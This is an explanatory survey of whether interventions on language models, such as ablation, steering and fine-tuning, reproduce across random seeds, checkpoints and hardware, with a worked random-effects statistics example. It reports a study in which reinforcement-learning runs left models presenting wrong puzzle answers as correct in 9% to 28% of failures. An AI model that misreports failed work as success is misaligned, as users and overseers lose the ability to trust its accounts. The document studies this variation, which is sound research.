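# Do interventions on neural networks reproduce across random seeds, checkpoints and deployment settings?

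## What does it mean for an intervention to reproduce?

An intervention on a neural network is a deliberate change to its training, weights or internal activity, made to see what the change causes. Researchers use interventions to find out which parts of a language model do what, and to strengthen or remove particular behaviours. Because training is expensive, most of these experiments use only one or a handful of trained networks, but the conclusion is often presented as a fact about networks of that kind. In the loosest sense, an intervention reproduces if its effect appears again when someone repeats the experiment. This definition doesn't specify how much of the experiment may change the second time, or how much of the first result must recur.

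### Training, seeds and checkpoints

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the network's output for a given input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves over a very large number of examples. Language models train mostly on text, and their main task during training is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most leading models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Each layer includes several attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens.

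Developers usually train in two stages. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, either with examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. *Olmo 3*, a language model whose developers describe its training in detail, went through both stages, each with sub-stages that had their own data and methods. The developers also released all the intermediate checkpoints, which are saved states of the network at different points in its training (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

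Training involves chance at several points. The program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. A computer produces these "random" choices from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used this to study chance by itself. They assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size share their code, source text and settings, but differ in the seeds that determine the starting weights and which text goes into each batch. Each run has 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 143,000.

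Those ten runs share a training recipe, which is everything the developer chooses, including architecture, data, optimiser and length of training. A training run is one execution of the recipe and produces one particular network.

### Fine-tuning, ablation and steering

Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the network further on selected material. A developer might train a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images, then compare how well it reads scans before and after. The comparison can also include unintended effects, such as worse performance on other tasks.

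Ablation removes or neutralises part of a network to see what depends on it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports ablations of induction heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and favour whatever followed it. On inputs that contained a pattern to continue, setting one induction head's attention weights to zero made little difference, but doing this to three or more heads reduced recall by about 75%. Removing any part of a network might do some damage, so a careful ablation needs a comparison. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) compares silencing a set of heads that tracked the context with silencing an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which had much less effect.

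Steering adds a vector to the network's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which an automatic procedure extracts using only a description of a character trait. If h is the residual stream at some layer and v is the vector for the trait, steering replaces h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

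### The treatment effect

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat questions of this sort as questions about cause and effect, and borrow their notation from the study of medical and social treatments. Let *a* be the treatment, for instance adding mathematical text to the training data, and let *y* be the outcome of interest, say a score on a reasoning test. There are then two potential outcomes: y(a), the score with the treatment, and y(∅), the score without it. For a recipe ψ the treatment effect is

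τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where E stands for the expected value, the average over whatever still varies by chance. The ideal experiment would train many models with the treatment and many without, and compare the averages. Nobody can afford that for the largest models.

What the average runs over depends on what belongs to the recipe. König and colleagues count the random seeds as part of it, so that a recipe contains everything one needs to repeat an individual run. For questions about retraining it is more useful to leave the seed out and average over it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, do so for BERT, an earlier language model from Google that they pretrained 25 times. Writing s for the seed, the effect becomes

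τ = E over s of [yₛ(a) − yₛ(∅)].

The expression in brackets is the effect in one network, and it is what a typical experiment measures. With ablation and steering it is easy to measure well, because the researcher can switch the intervention on and off in the same network and observe both outcomes. Ten thousand test questions will pin it down to a fraction of a per cent. They do nothing for the average over s, since every one of those questions went to the same network. As evidence about the recipe, the experiment has a sample size of one, and a single value carries no information about how widely the others scatter. (How to estimate τ from several runs is a statistical matter of its own.)

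The effect of an intervention can vary widely between training runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to solve arithmetic puzzles. The reward depended on solving the puzzle and ignored what the model said about its failures. Before this training, the model admitted failure in 0.677 of its failed attempts. After 20 separate training runs from the same starting model, the average was 0.628, a drop of about 0.05. But individual runs ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, with ten above the starting model and ten below it. A laboratory that trained only once could have truthfully reported that reinforcement learning cut admissions by 0.42 or raised them by 0.23. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490, so this headline score would not have revealed how much admissions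 varied.

Comparisons of recipes have the same problem. The argument that recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, and B is therefore worse assumes that a second run of A would score x again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first relied on this argument, then tested the assumption by varying only the seed. The spread between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote.

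Sometimes an intervention only needs to work on one network. If a company serves a single model to the public and wants to know whether an ablation removes a dangerous behaviour from it, other networks that the same recipe might have produced seem irrelevant. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, accept this for practical work, where people care about the particular instance they use. Their criticism concerns scientific conclusions, where the instance is only a means of studying something more general. Sellam and colleagues similarly distinguish the "artifact", the particular trained network, from the "procedure" that made it. Tests on one artifact can support a claim about that artifact, but they may not support a claim about "language models" in general.

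### What comes back

Two experimenters can agree that an effect "replicated" and mean different things, because at least five parts of a result can reproduce or fail to reproduce more or less independently.

| Part of the result | It reproduces if, in the second network, |
|---|---|
| Sign | the intervention moves the outcome in the same direction |
| Size | the intervention moves the outcome by about the same amount |
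| Place | the effect arises in a similar part of the network, such as the middle layers |
| Procedure | the same method of search or extraction again finds something that works |
| Exact vector or component | the very vector, or the head with the very same number, does the same job |

In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, even the sign of the effect was random. Reproduction in the sense of the table's bottom row is almost certain to fail between networks that started from different random weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary. A job done by head 1 of layer 3 in one run could just as easily be done by head 2 of that layer in another.

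It is less clear whether a mechanism must form in the same place to count as reproduced. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same time in every run, around step 1,000, but in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott therefore separates several ways in which two networks can have "the same" mechanism: it may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar time, connect to similar neighbours, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. In his view, only the first is strictly necessary, and the others add confidence that the mechanism is the same.

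The difference between reproducing a procedure and reproducing a vector is the easiest to overlook, and an invented example may help. In a toy network, A, the residual stream has two coordinates. The first encodes how polite the coming reply will be, and the second encodes how long it will be. A researcher subtracts the stream's average over rude replies, (1, 1), from its average over polite replies, (3, 1), to get the steering vector (2, 0). Adding this vector to the stream raises the share of polite replies from 40% to 70%.

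Suppose that another seed produces network B, which is A with the two coordinates swapped, along with every weight that reads from or writes to them. B gives the same output as A for every input. B's averages are (1, 3) and (1, 1), so its steering vector is (0, 2), and adding this vector to B raises politeness from 40% to 70%, the same as in A. Sign, size, place and procedure have all reproduced. But the two steering vectors are at right angles, and adding A's vector to B makes replies longer but no politer.

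In real reruns, the sign and size of the effect may also fail to reproduce. The toy case still shows that two networks can behave alike without the same vector working in both. An auditor who can rerun the extraction on every new model needs only the procedure to reproduce, but someone who publishes a vector for others to load into their own models needs the vector itself to work in those models.

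### Repeating, retraining and changing the recipe

Researchers have not agreed on what "reproducibility" means. In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) cite a review of 34 definitions and interpretations of "reproducibility" and related terms, which found no agreed definition. They also cite a survey at a computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart. Their own scheme classifies studies by who does them and how much of the design changes, while *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) classifies them by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. Neither scheme distinguishes studies by whether the second experiment used the same trained network, which is the most important distinction for interventions.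 An outside team that writes all its code from scratch but tests the same checkpoint as the first team learns nothing about any other training run.

Repeating a measurement on the same model is the weakest form of repetition. It can expose a bug, a lucky choice of test questions or a result that depends on the wording of a prompt, and these problems are common enough to make it worth doing. Rerunning the training with an identical seed and set-up is usually no stronger a test, because it tends to produce the same network. When Feng and colleagues did this, they got the same result bit for bit, five times out of five. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that fixing the seed to make a number repeatable can produce a conclusion that depends on that seed. They repeatedly trained eight image-recognition architectures on the simple task of recognising handwritten digits, and the ranking changed greatly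 from one trial to the next. On a harder set of images it was more stable. They add that nobody could have known whether the ranking was stable without training more than once.

Retraining the same recipe with new seeds tests whether an effect belongs to the recipe or to one network. Experiments with the same number of seeds can test quite different amounts of the recipe, depending on how far back the retraining goes. Sellam and colleagues repeated all of pretraining. Feng and colleagues started 20 runs from one model that had already been pretrained and given some fine-tuning, so those runs capture the randomness in reinforcement learning but not in earlier stages. They ran another 20 from a separately fine-tuned starting model, with a similar outcome. Runs that start from the same checkpoint also inherit its numbering of heads and coordinates, so it at least makes sense to ask whether a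 vector from one works in another.

Testing a different recipe means changing the architecture, the data or the model size, or training for longer. Feng and colleagues repeated their experiment on OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family. The rate at which the model admitted failure again ranged widely over 20 runs, from 0.072 to 0.903, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.375 and 0.492. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, admissions still varied a good deal, but so did puzzle-solving, and the contrast between the two was less clear. The finding that admission rates vary widely between runs carried over from recipe to recipe, though no single run's rate would have carried over even to the next seed.

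A failure at this last level is hard to interpret without retraining. Suppose an ablation works in one model and does nothing in a second model trained on different data. The two networks differ in both data and seed, so either could be responsible, and comparing one network from each recipe cannot show which. König and colleagues cite work in which conclusions about the best training data flipped when other training settings changed, so results can depend on the recipe. But to attribute a particular failure to the recipe, we need to know how much the effect varies among networks that share a recipe.

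## Why do two runs of the same training end in different models?

Two runs of the same training recipe initially differ only in arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, the order of the examples, or how a chip rounds a sum. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a difference at one step carries into all the later ones. Whether the difference is noticeable at the end depends on which behaviour is examined.

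### Where chance enters

Besides random starting weights and a shuffled data order, many training recipes include other random steps. Image classifiers, for instance, usually train on randomly flipped or cropped pictures. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The networks classified about 90% of test images correctly. Across runs, the standard deviation of this accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for flips and crops, and 0.22 when the only difference was in the low-level library that does the arithmetic on the chip. When everything varied at once, it was 0.26. Four independent contributions would have combined to about 0.47, so the effects don't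 add up that way, and any one source alone produces nearly all the variation.

Small language models seem to behave similarly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss (the prediction error that training reduces) of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These are rough estimates from five runs per condition. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares whole loss curves of a 124-million-weight model and finds a larger average gap between runs for data order (0.016) than for starting weights (0.011). Benchmark scores can vary much more than the loss. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights differed substantially on benchmarks even when they had read the same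 text in the same order.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance because the model generates its own training data. The program samples several answers to each problem, checks them, and makes the successful ones more likely. If two runs sample different answers, they reward different answers, and the updated models then generate different answers to the next problem. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic puzzles, each update used eight sampled answers to each of four puzzles, or 9,600 answers over 300 updates.

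The least visible source of difference is arithmetic. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Training involves a huge number of long sums, and graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into pieces. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that on identical hardware, the software and the shape of the input almost always determine the order. It found truly random ordering only in a few specialised routines. The order may differ between GPU generations, and the chips' matrix units also round differently internally, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. In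 reinforcement learning, the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights can compute different probabilities for the same token. *Detent* (2026) describes this mismatch and several systems that remove it.

Developers can remove this source of variation, but doing so can slow the computation. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at around 15% for the library they tested, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites about 20% for matrix multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large language model, reports fixed-order arithmetic through pretraining, post-training and use, with minimal overhead. Fixed-order arithmetic makes bugs easier to find but, as with a fixed seed, a repeatable run may not be typical.

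### How training amplifies a small difference

Summers and Dinneen also trained an image classifier twice, changing only a single weight before the second run, by the smallest amount the computer can store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both ended up close to 90%. When the researchers repeated this many times with different weights, the finished networks varied roughly as much as if every source of randomness had been active. The sources have such similar effects because each changes at least one weight slightly, and training amplifies the difference.

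Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when in training this sensitivity arises. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, nudged the copy's weights, and trained both to the end on the same data in the same order with no other randomness. To see whether the two results were really different solutions, they blended the two sets of weights θ and θ′ in every proportion α and measured how badly the blends performed. The "barrier" is the largest value of

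ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′),

where ℓ is the loss. If the barrier is zero, the networks lie in one connected low-loss region, and averaging them works. A high barrier means that training has taken them to separate regions.

Changing one weight at the start was enough to produce a high barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only very large ones (10% of the scale of the starting weights) had any effect. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues think the networks compute different functions and are not reordered versions of each other, although a better matching method might overturn this. Despite the name "butterfly effect", the measured gaps did not grow exponentially, as they would in textbook chaos, where a gap of size ε grows like εe^(λt) over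 time t. What drives the gaps is still unclear. Longer warm-up and wider, shallower networks reduced the sensitivity at the start but did not remove it.

A result from Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with this. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let one source of randomness vary, and still got nearly the full spread in accuracy. But their randomness continued until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues perturbed training once and then kept everything fixed. After its early phase, a network may be little affected by one perturbation but still diverge under thousands. The two teams also measured different outcomes, so both results can be right.

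Fine-tuning starts from a network that is well past this phase, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. More pretraining made image models more stable, but on two of the language tasks they tried with BERT, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining was the least stable. The language model OLMo showed a similar tendency on mathematics problems.

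### What the objective leaves open

Amplification explains why runs end in different networks, but not why those networks agree well on some measures and badly on others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses underspecification to explain this pattern. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. The procedure has no criterion for choosing among them, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one it returns.

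D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only that rate. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second about 40%. A program that fits the curve will return one pair or the other depending on where its search began. D'Amour and colleagues found fits whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

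Neural networks have vastly more freedom than two parameters. The same researchers trained an image classifier 50 times with different seeds. On ordinary test images accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Picking the run with the best ordinary score would not have helped, since the ordinary score was at most weakly related to scores on corrupted images. With BERT, they fine-tuned models to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well, with scores from 0.87 to 0.90, but they differed in their reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs: the correlation between a model's associations and actual employment figures ran from 0.3 to 0.7. (Some of these models also differed in their pretraining seed.)

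D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a model learns a bad shortcut because it works on the training data. A skin-cancer classifier may learn to look for the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots, because the marks predict the diagnosis in the training pictures. Every rerun should then have the same fault. If the reruns behave differently instead, the training data did not determine which behaviour the model would learn. The results in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) fit this second case. Neither starting weights nor data order affected accuracy on familiar kinds of input, but both affected behaviour on unfamiliar kinds, and by similar amounts.

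### How often a whole pretraining run is an outlier

The reruns discussed so far were roughly equal in quality, but occasionally a run goes badly. The PolyPythias suite, which has ten runs at each of five model sizes, gives a rough idea of how often. Van der Wal and colleagues compared final accuracy on four tasks and found that two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size, 410 million weights (seeds 3 and 4), and they were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training.

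Two of the 50 runs failed, both among the ten largest models. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, which is too wide a range to tell whether larger models fail more often. The suite also has no models above 410 million weights. An outlier can also mislead anyone who happens to study it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) traces which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of learning. The pattern was much the same across ordinary seeds but qualitatively different in seed 3.

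The weights of the two bad runs showed signs of trouble long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, then fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs left one of the states too early and later fell back. The states were little use as a warning, because predicting the final score reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

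The other 48 runs had very similar learning curves, and van der Wal and colleagues call pretraining "largely stable". The runs agreed less on individual questions. Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they give identical answers, settled at about 0.5 between seeds. Two runs can thus get the same share of questions right while often choosing different answers. Similarly, Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagreed with each other on nearly 11% of images, whatever the source of randomness.

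### Admitting failure: a behaviour that training left open

Feng and colleagues provide the most detailed case of underspecification in a language model's post-training. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 865 correct puzzle solutions and 135 examples in which the writer tries, fails and says so. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct solutions. Across the 20 runs, the final rate of admitting failure ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. Its standard deviation was 0.185, 3.9 times that of the solve rate (0.047), and the two rates were practically uncorrelated. When a model didn't admit failure, it either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of all failures, depending on the run.

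Some of this spread comes from the measurement. The main detector looks for fixed phrases such as "unable to find", so a run that only changed its wording would seem to have stopped admitting failure. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation fell to 0.113, still more than twice that of the solve rate. The choice of test puzzles matters less. The researchers had picked 20 puzzles on which the starting model failed and said so, but admissions varied just as widely across runs on the other 80 puzzles in their test set.

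The runs diverged over time, with the standard deviation of their admission rates rising from 0.061 at step 15 to 0.185 at step 300. A run's rank at step 150 was a poor predictor of its final rank.

**Floating-point differences alone.** Each update adds up the contributions of 32 sampled answers. The program can process all 32 together, or handle them in smaller batches and sum the results. In exact arithmetic the update is identical either way. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only the batch size:

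| Answers processed together | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

Each row is a single run, so the rows can't establish a trend across batch sizes. Rounding alone spread the admission rates about as widely as 20 different seeds did, as one would expect from Summers and Dinneen's work. Moving a run from one type of GPU to another lowered its admission rate from 0.787 to 0.204, while its solve rate stayed similar.

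The researchers also saved the complete training state at step 150, including the optimiser's memory and the position in the data, and continued training from it ten times with different random sampling. The ten continuations ended with admission rates from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the most striking of eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral code phrase instead of an admission. Continuations typically varied much less, with a median standard deviation of 0.10 across the eight tests, but that is still enough to show that the first half of training had not settled the outcome.

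To test whether admissions of failure are a special case, Feng and colleagues added a phrase irrelevant to the task, "Thanks for the question.", to half of the fine-tuning examples, regardless of whether the solution was right. The fine-tuned model used it about half the time. After reinforcement learning that neither rewarded nor penalized it, 20 runs used it at rates from 0 to 0.90. Its use became almost perfectly reproducible when the fine-tuning examples followed a rule for when to include it. In that version, every prompt ended in a marker, A or B, and the examples contained the phrase after A and never after B. All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300, with the other at 0.993.

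How firmly the examples tie a phrase to a situation doesn't fully explain the spread between runs. In another set of experiments, the examples replaced the admission of failure with a fixed nonsense line. A line about a copper kettle ended at rates between 0.59 and 0.94, while "Roses are red, violets are blue" ended between 0.10 and 0.91, even though both were used in the same situation. The reward also affects admissions, because this kind of training makes every token in a failed answer less likely, including the honest sentence at the end. Feng and colleagues removed this side effect in 20 pairs of runs and found no detectable reduction in the spread.

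### How far the finding extends

On a second reasoning task, finding the shortest path through a grid, admission rates ranged even more widely, from 0 to 0.986. Over 19 runs of a larger, 7-billion-weight Qwen model, admission rates ranged from 0 to 0.770, but solve rates also ranged from 0.150 to 0.561. With a 32-billion-weight model, the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and asked for honest reports in the prompt. Over eight runs, admission rates ranged from 0.056 to 0.628 by the strict detector, and solve rates from 0.302 to 0.619. The results for these two larger models show that admission rates remain unstable at these sizes, but not that they vary while ability stays stable.

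Rewarded skills do not always vary much between runs of large models. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates between 46.8% and 48.8% for three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-weight model, and in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) the coding scores of 32-billion-weight models had standard deviations of half a percentage point or less across three seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026), which is unrelated to admissions, also found variation in unrewarded behaviour. In three runs with a reward for accuracy, a behavioural effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two reward schemes being compared.

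Feng and colleagues saw no comparably large spread in Gemma-2-2B or in a distilled version of Qwen, though they had only three runs of each. With PPO, another training algorithm, admissions stayed between 0.673 and 0.814 over eight runs. They chose artificial tasks because a program can check every answer, so their results don't show how common the problem is in deployed systems.

### A penalty for drifting, and its price

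The obvious remedy is to reward admissions directly. That works when developers know in advance which behaviour they want and can score it, and when the model still shows it sometimes, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen something that never gets sampled. Feng and colleagues tried a more general method that doesn't require a list of desirable behaviours. They kept a frozen copy of the starting model and penalised the trained model for drifting away from it, but only on failed answers in the correct format. For each token, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the starting model minus the logarithm of its probability now. The penalty is proportional to

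eʳ − r − 1,

which is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. A token that has become half as likely as it was contributes 0.31, before scaling by a small coefficient.

| Setting | Standard deviation of admissions, without → with penalty | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, arithmetic puzzles | 0.189 → 0.089 | −6.0 points |
| 1.5B model, shortest path | reduced to about 30% of its former size | −8.3 points |
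| 7B model, arithmetic puzzles | 0.281 → 0.090 | +6.9 points |

The gain at 7B comes from one model on one task, and Feng and colleagues don't conclude from it that the penalty has no drawbacks at larger scales. Part of the benefit at 1.5B arises because penalised runs learn more slowly and so have less opportunity to diverge. Unpenalised runs had reached about the same solve rate by step 150, when their standard deviation was 0.139, compared with 0.089 for penalised runs, so slower learning accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The method also preserves the starting model's behaviour, and makes admissions more consistent without necessarily making them more frequent. The average admission rate hardly changed at 1.5B but rose from 0.32 to 0.80 at 7B.

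Penalising drift only around the point where an admission would begin might lower performance less, but when Feng and colleagues tried this on a stretch of 16 tokens, they detected no reduction in the spread. Penalising drift only in the failed reasoning before that point worked about as well as the full penalty and lowered performance by about as much, 6.4 points. That reasoning is also the part of the answer most closely tied to learning the task, which may be why they could not get the stability without the loss in performance at this size.

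## How is an effect measured across training runs?

Training runs that use the same recipe can differ as widely as those of Feng and colleagues did, so measuring an effect requires several runs and some statistical analysis. Many of the statistical methods come from medicine, where researchers have long had to combine trials with conflicting results.

An invented example will do for the whole section. A laboratory wants to know whether adding examples of refusals to its fine-tuning data makes its models refuse more harmful requests. It has five base models from the same pretraining recipe, each with a different seed. It fine-tunes every base model twice, once with the added examples and once without, and puts about 550 freshly drawn harmful requests to each of the resulting models. The effect is the difference in refusal rate, in percentage points:

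| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 12 | 9 | 15 | −2 | 6 |

Each effect has a standard error of 3 points. If the laboratory tested the same two models again on new requests, the result would typically move by about that much.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

With 55,000 requests per model, that standard error would fall to 0.3, and the first pair alone might give an effect of 12 ± 0.6. The fourth pair alone might give an equally precise estimate that the added examples make refusals slightly less common.

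*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a similar case from network engineering. A student simulates a million packets in one run and computes a standard error with n = 1,000,000. All the packets share one network layout and one seed, so the student has observed a single experimental unit a million times. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. The remedy is to find the level at which the experimental conditions are randomly redrawn, summarise each unit at that level by one number, and compute the standard error from those numbers. For a claim about a training recipe, that level is the training run.

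A formula shows why more prompts can't replace more runs. Let τ² be the variance of the true effect from run to run, v the noise that a single prompt contributes, m the number of prompts per run and n the number of runs. If each run gets its own prompts, the mean effect has the variance

τ²/n + v/(nm).

More prompts shrink only the second term. Knopov and Shvai (2026) derive this decomposition for image-detection scores in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* and call the remaining part the seed-level floor. In the example, τ is about 5.8 (derived below). A hundred times as many requests would reduce the standard error of the mean effect from 2.9 points to 2.6. Five more pairs of runs, with 550 requests per model, would reduce it to about 2.1.

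Checkpoints from the same training run don count as separate runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of one run. Its statistical models allow for a deviation shared by all of a run's checkpoints, so twenty checkpoints from one unusual run aren't counted as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

### The average effect

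The mean of the five effects is 8 points, but how uncertain it is depends on what the laboratory wants to know.

An analysis that treats the runs as fixed applies only to these five pairs of networks, so the requests are the only source of uncertainty. Averaging five independent measurements reduces the standard error from 3 to 3/√5 = 1.34, and the 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.34, or about 5.4 to 10.6.

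To estimate what the added examples do under this recipe in general, the laboratory treats the five pairs as a sample from all the pairs it could have trained. The effects differ from their mean by 4, 1, 7, −10 and −2. Their squares add up to 170, so the sample variance is 170/4 = 42.5 and the standard error of the mean is √(42.5/5) = 2.9. Because five values give only a rough estimate of the variance, the multiplier is 2.776, from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The 95% interval is about −0.1 to 16.1.

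The second interval is three times as wide as the first and just includes zero. A multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from 2.3 to 13.7, and the effect would look well established. When the conclusion depends on a correction like this, it is sensible to train more models. The laboratory doesn't need to widen the interval further to account for the limited number of requests, because that noise is already part of the spread among the five measured effects.

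### How much of the variation is real

Some of that spread would exist even if the intervention had exactly the same effect in every pair. The usual way to separate the two parts is a random-effects model, in which run i has a true effect θᵢ drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the experimenter observes θᵢ plus measurement error. The variance of the observed effects is then τ² plus the error variance:

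42.5 = τ² + 3², so τ² = 33.5 and τ ≈ 5.8.

The between-run standard deviation τ is in the same units as the effect. In another pair of runs, the true effect would typically be about 6 points above or below the average.

Dividing 33.5 by 42.5 gives 79%, the share of the observed variance that is real. Meta-analysts call this share I². According to *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (2026), authors often mistake it for the amount of variation. If the laboratory had used 55,000 requests per model, τ would still be about 5.8, but I² would exceed 99% because there would be hardly any measurement noise. Judging whether the variation matters in practice therefore requires τ.

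A related statistic, Q, tests whether the true effects differ at all. It is the sum of the squared deviations divided by the error variance, here 170/9 = 18.9. If all five true effects were equal, Q would average 4 and would exceed 18.9 less than once in a thousand experiments. The true effects therefore almost certainly differ, but five runs are too few to estimate precisely how much. A 95% interval for τ extends from about 2.5 to 18.5 points.

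Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, show how misleading an average can be without τ. They compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, in which the results agreed closely, with 80 artificial trials in which the results varied widely. Both sets gave the same mean and standard error, because the larger number of artificial trials offset the disagreement among them, but a doctor would draw very different conclusions from the two sets.

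### What the next run might give

Another laboratory plans to train a sixth pair and test it in the same way. The new result will differ from 8 for three reasons: the true effect varies between runs (variance 33.5), the new measurement has noise (9), and the mean of 8 is itself an estimate (42.5/5 = 8.5). These variances add up to 51, which gives a standard deviation of 7.1. The 95% prediction interval is therefore 8 ± 2.776 × 7.1, or about −12 to 28.

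An effect of −5 in the second laboratory would not show that the original finding failed to replicate, because −5 is well inside the interval calculated from the first laboratory's data. Five results that vary this much give such a wide interval that one new pair of runs could hardly contradict the original experiment.

The effect that the second laboratory measures isn't quite the true effect in its models. For the true effect, Higgins and colleagues propose

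μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²),

where μ̂ is the estimated mean, SE its standard error, and t comes from the t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. For the example, this gives −12.6 to 28.6. One would expect a narrower range without the new measurement's noise, but the formula uses three degrees of freedom where the earlier calculation used four, and the larger multiplier (3.18) cancels the gain. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this choice of degrees of freedom an ad hoc way of allowing for uncertainty in τ.

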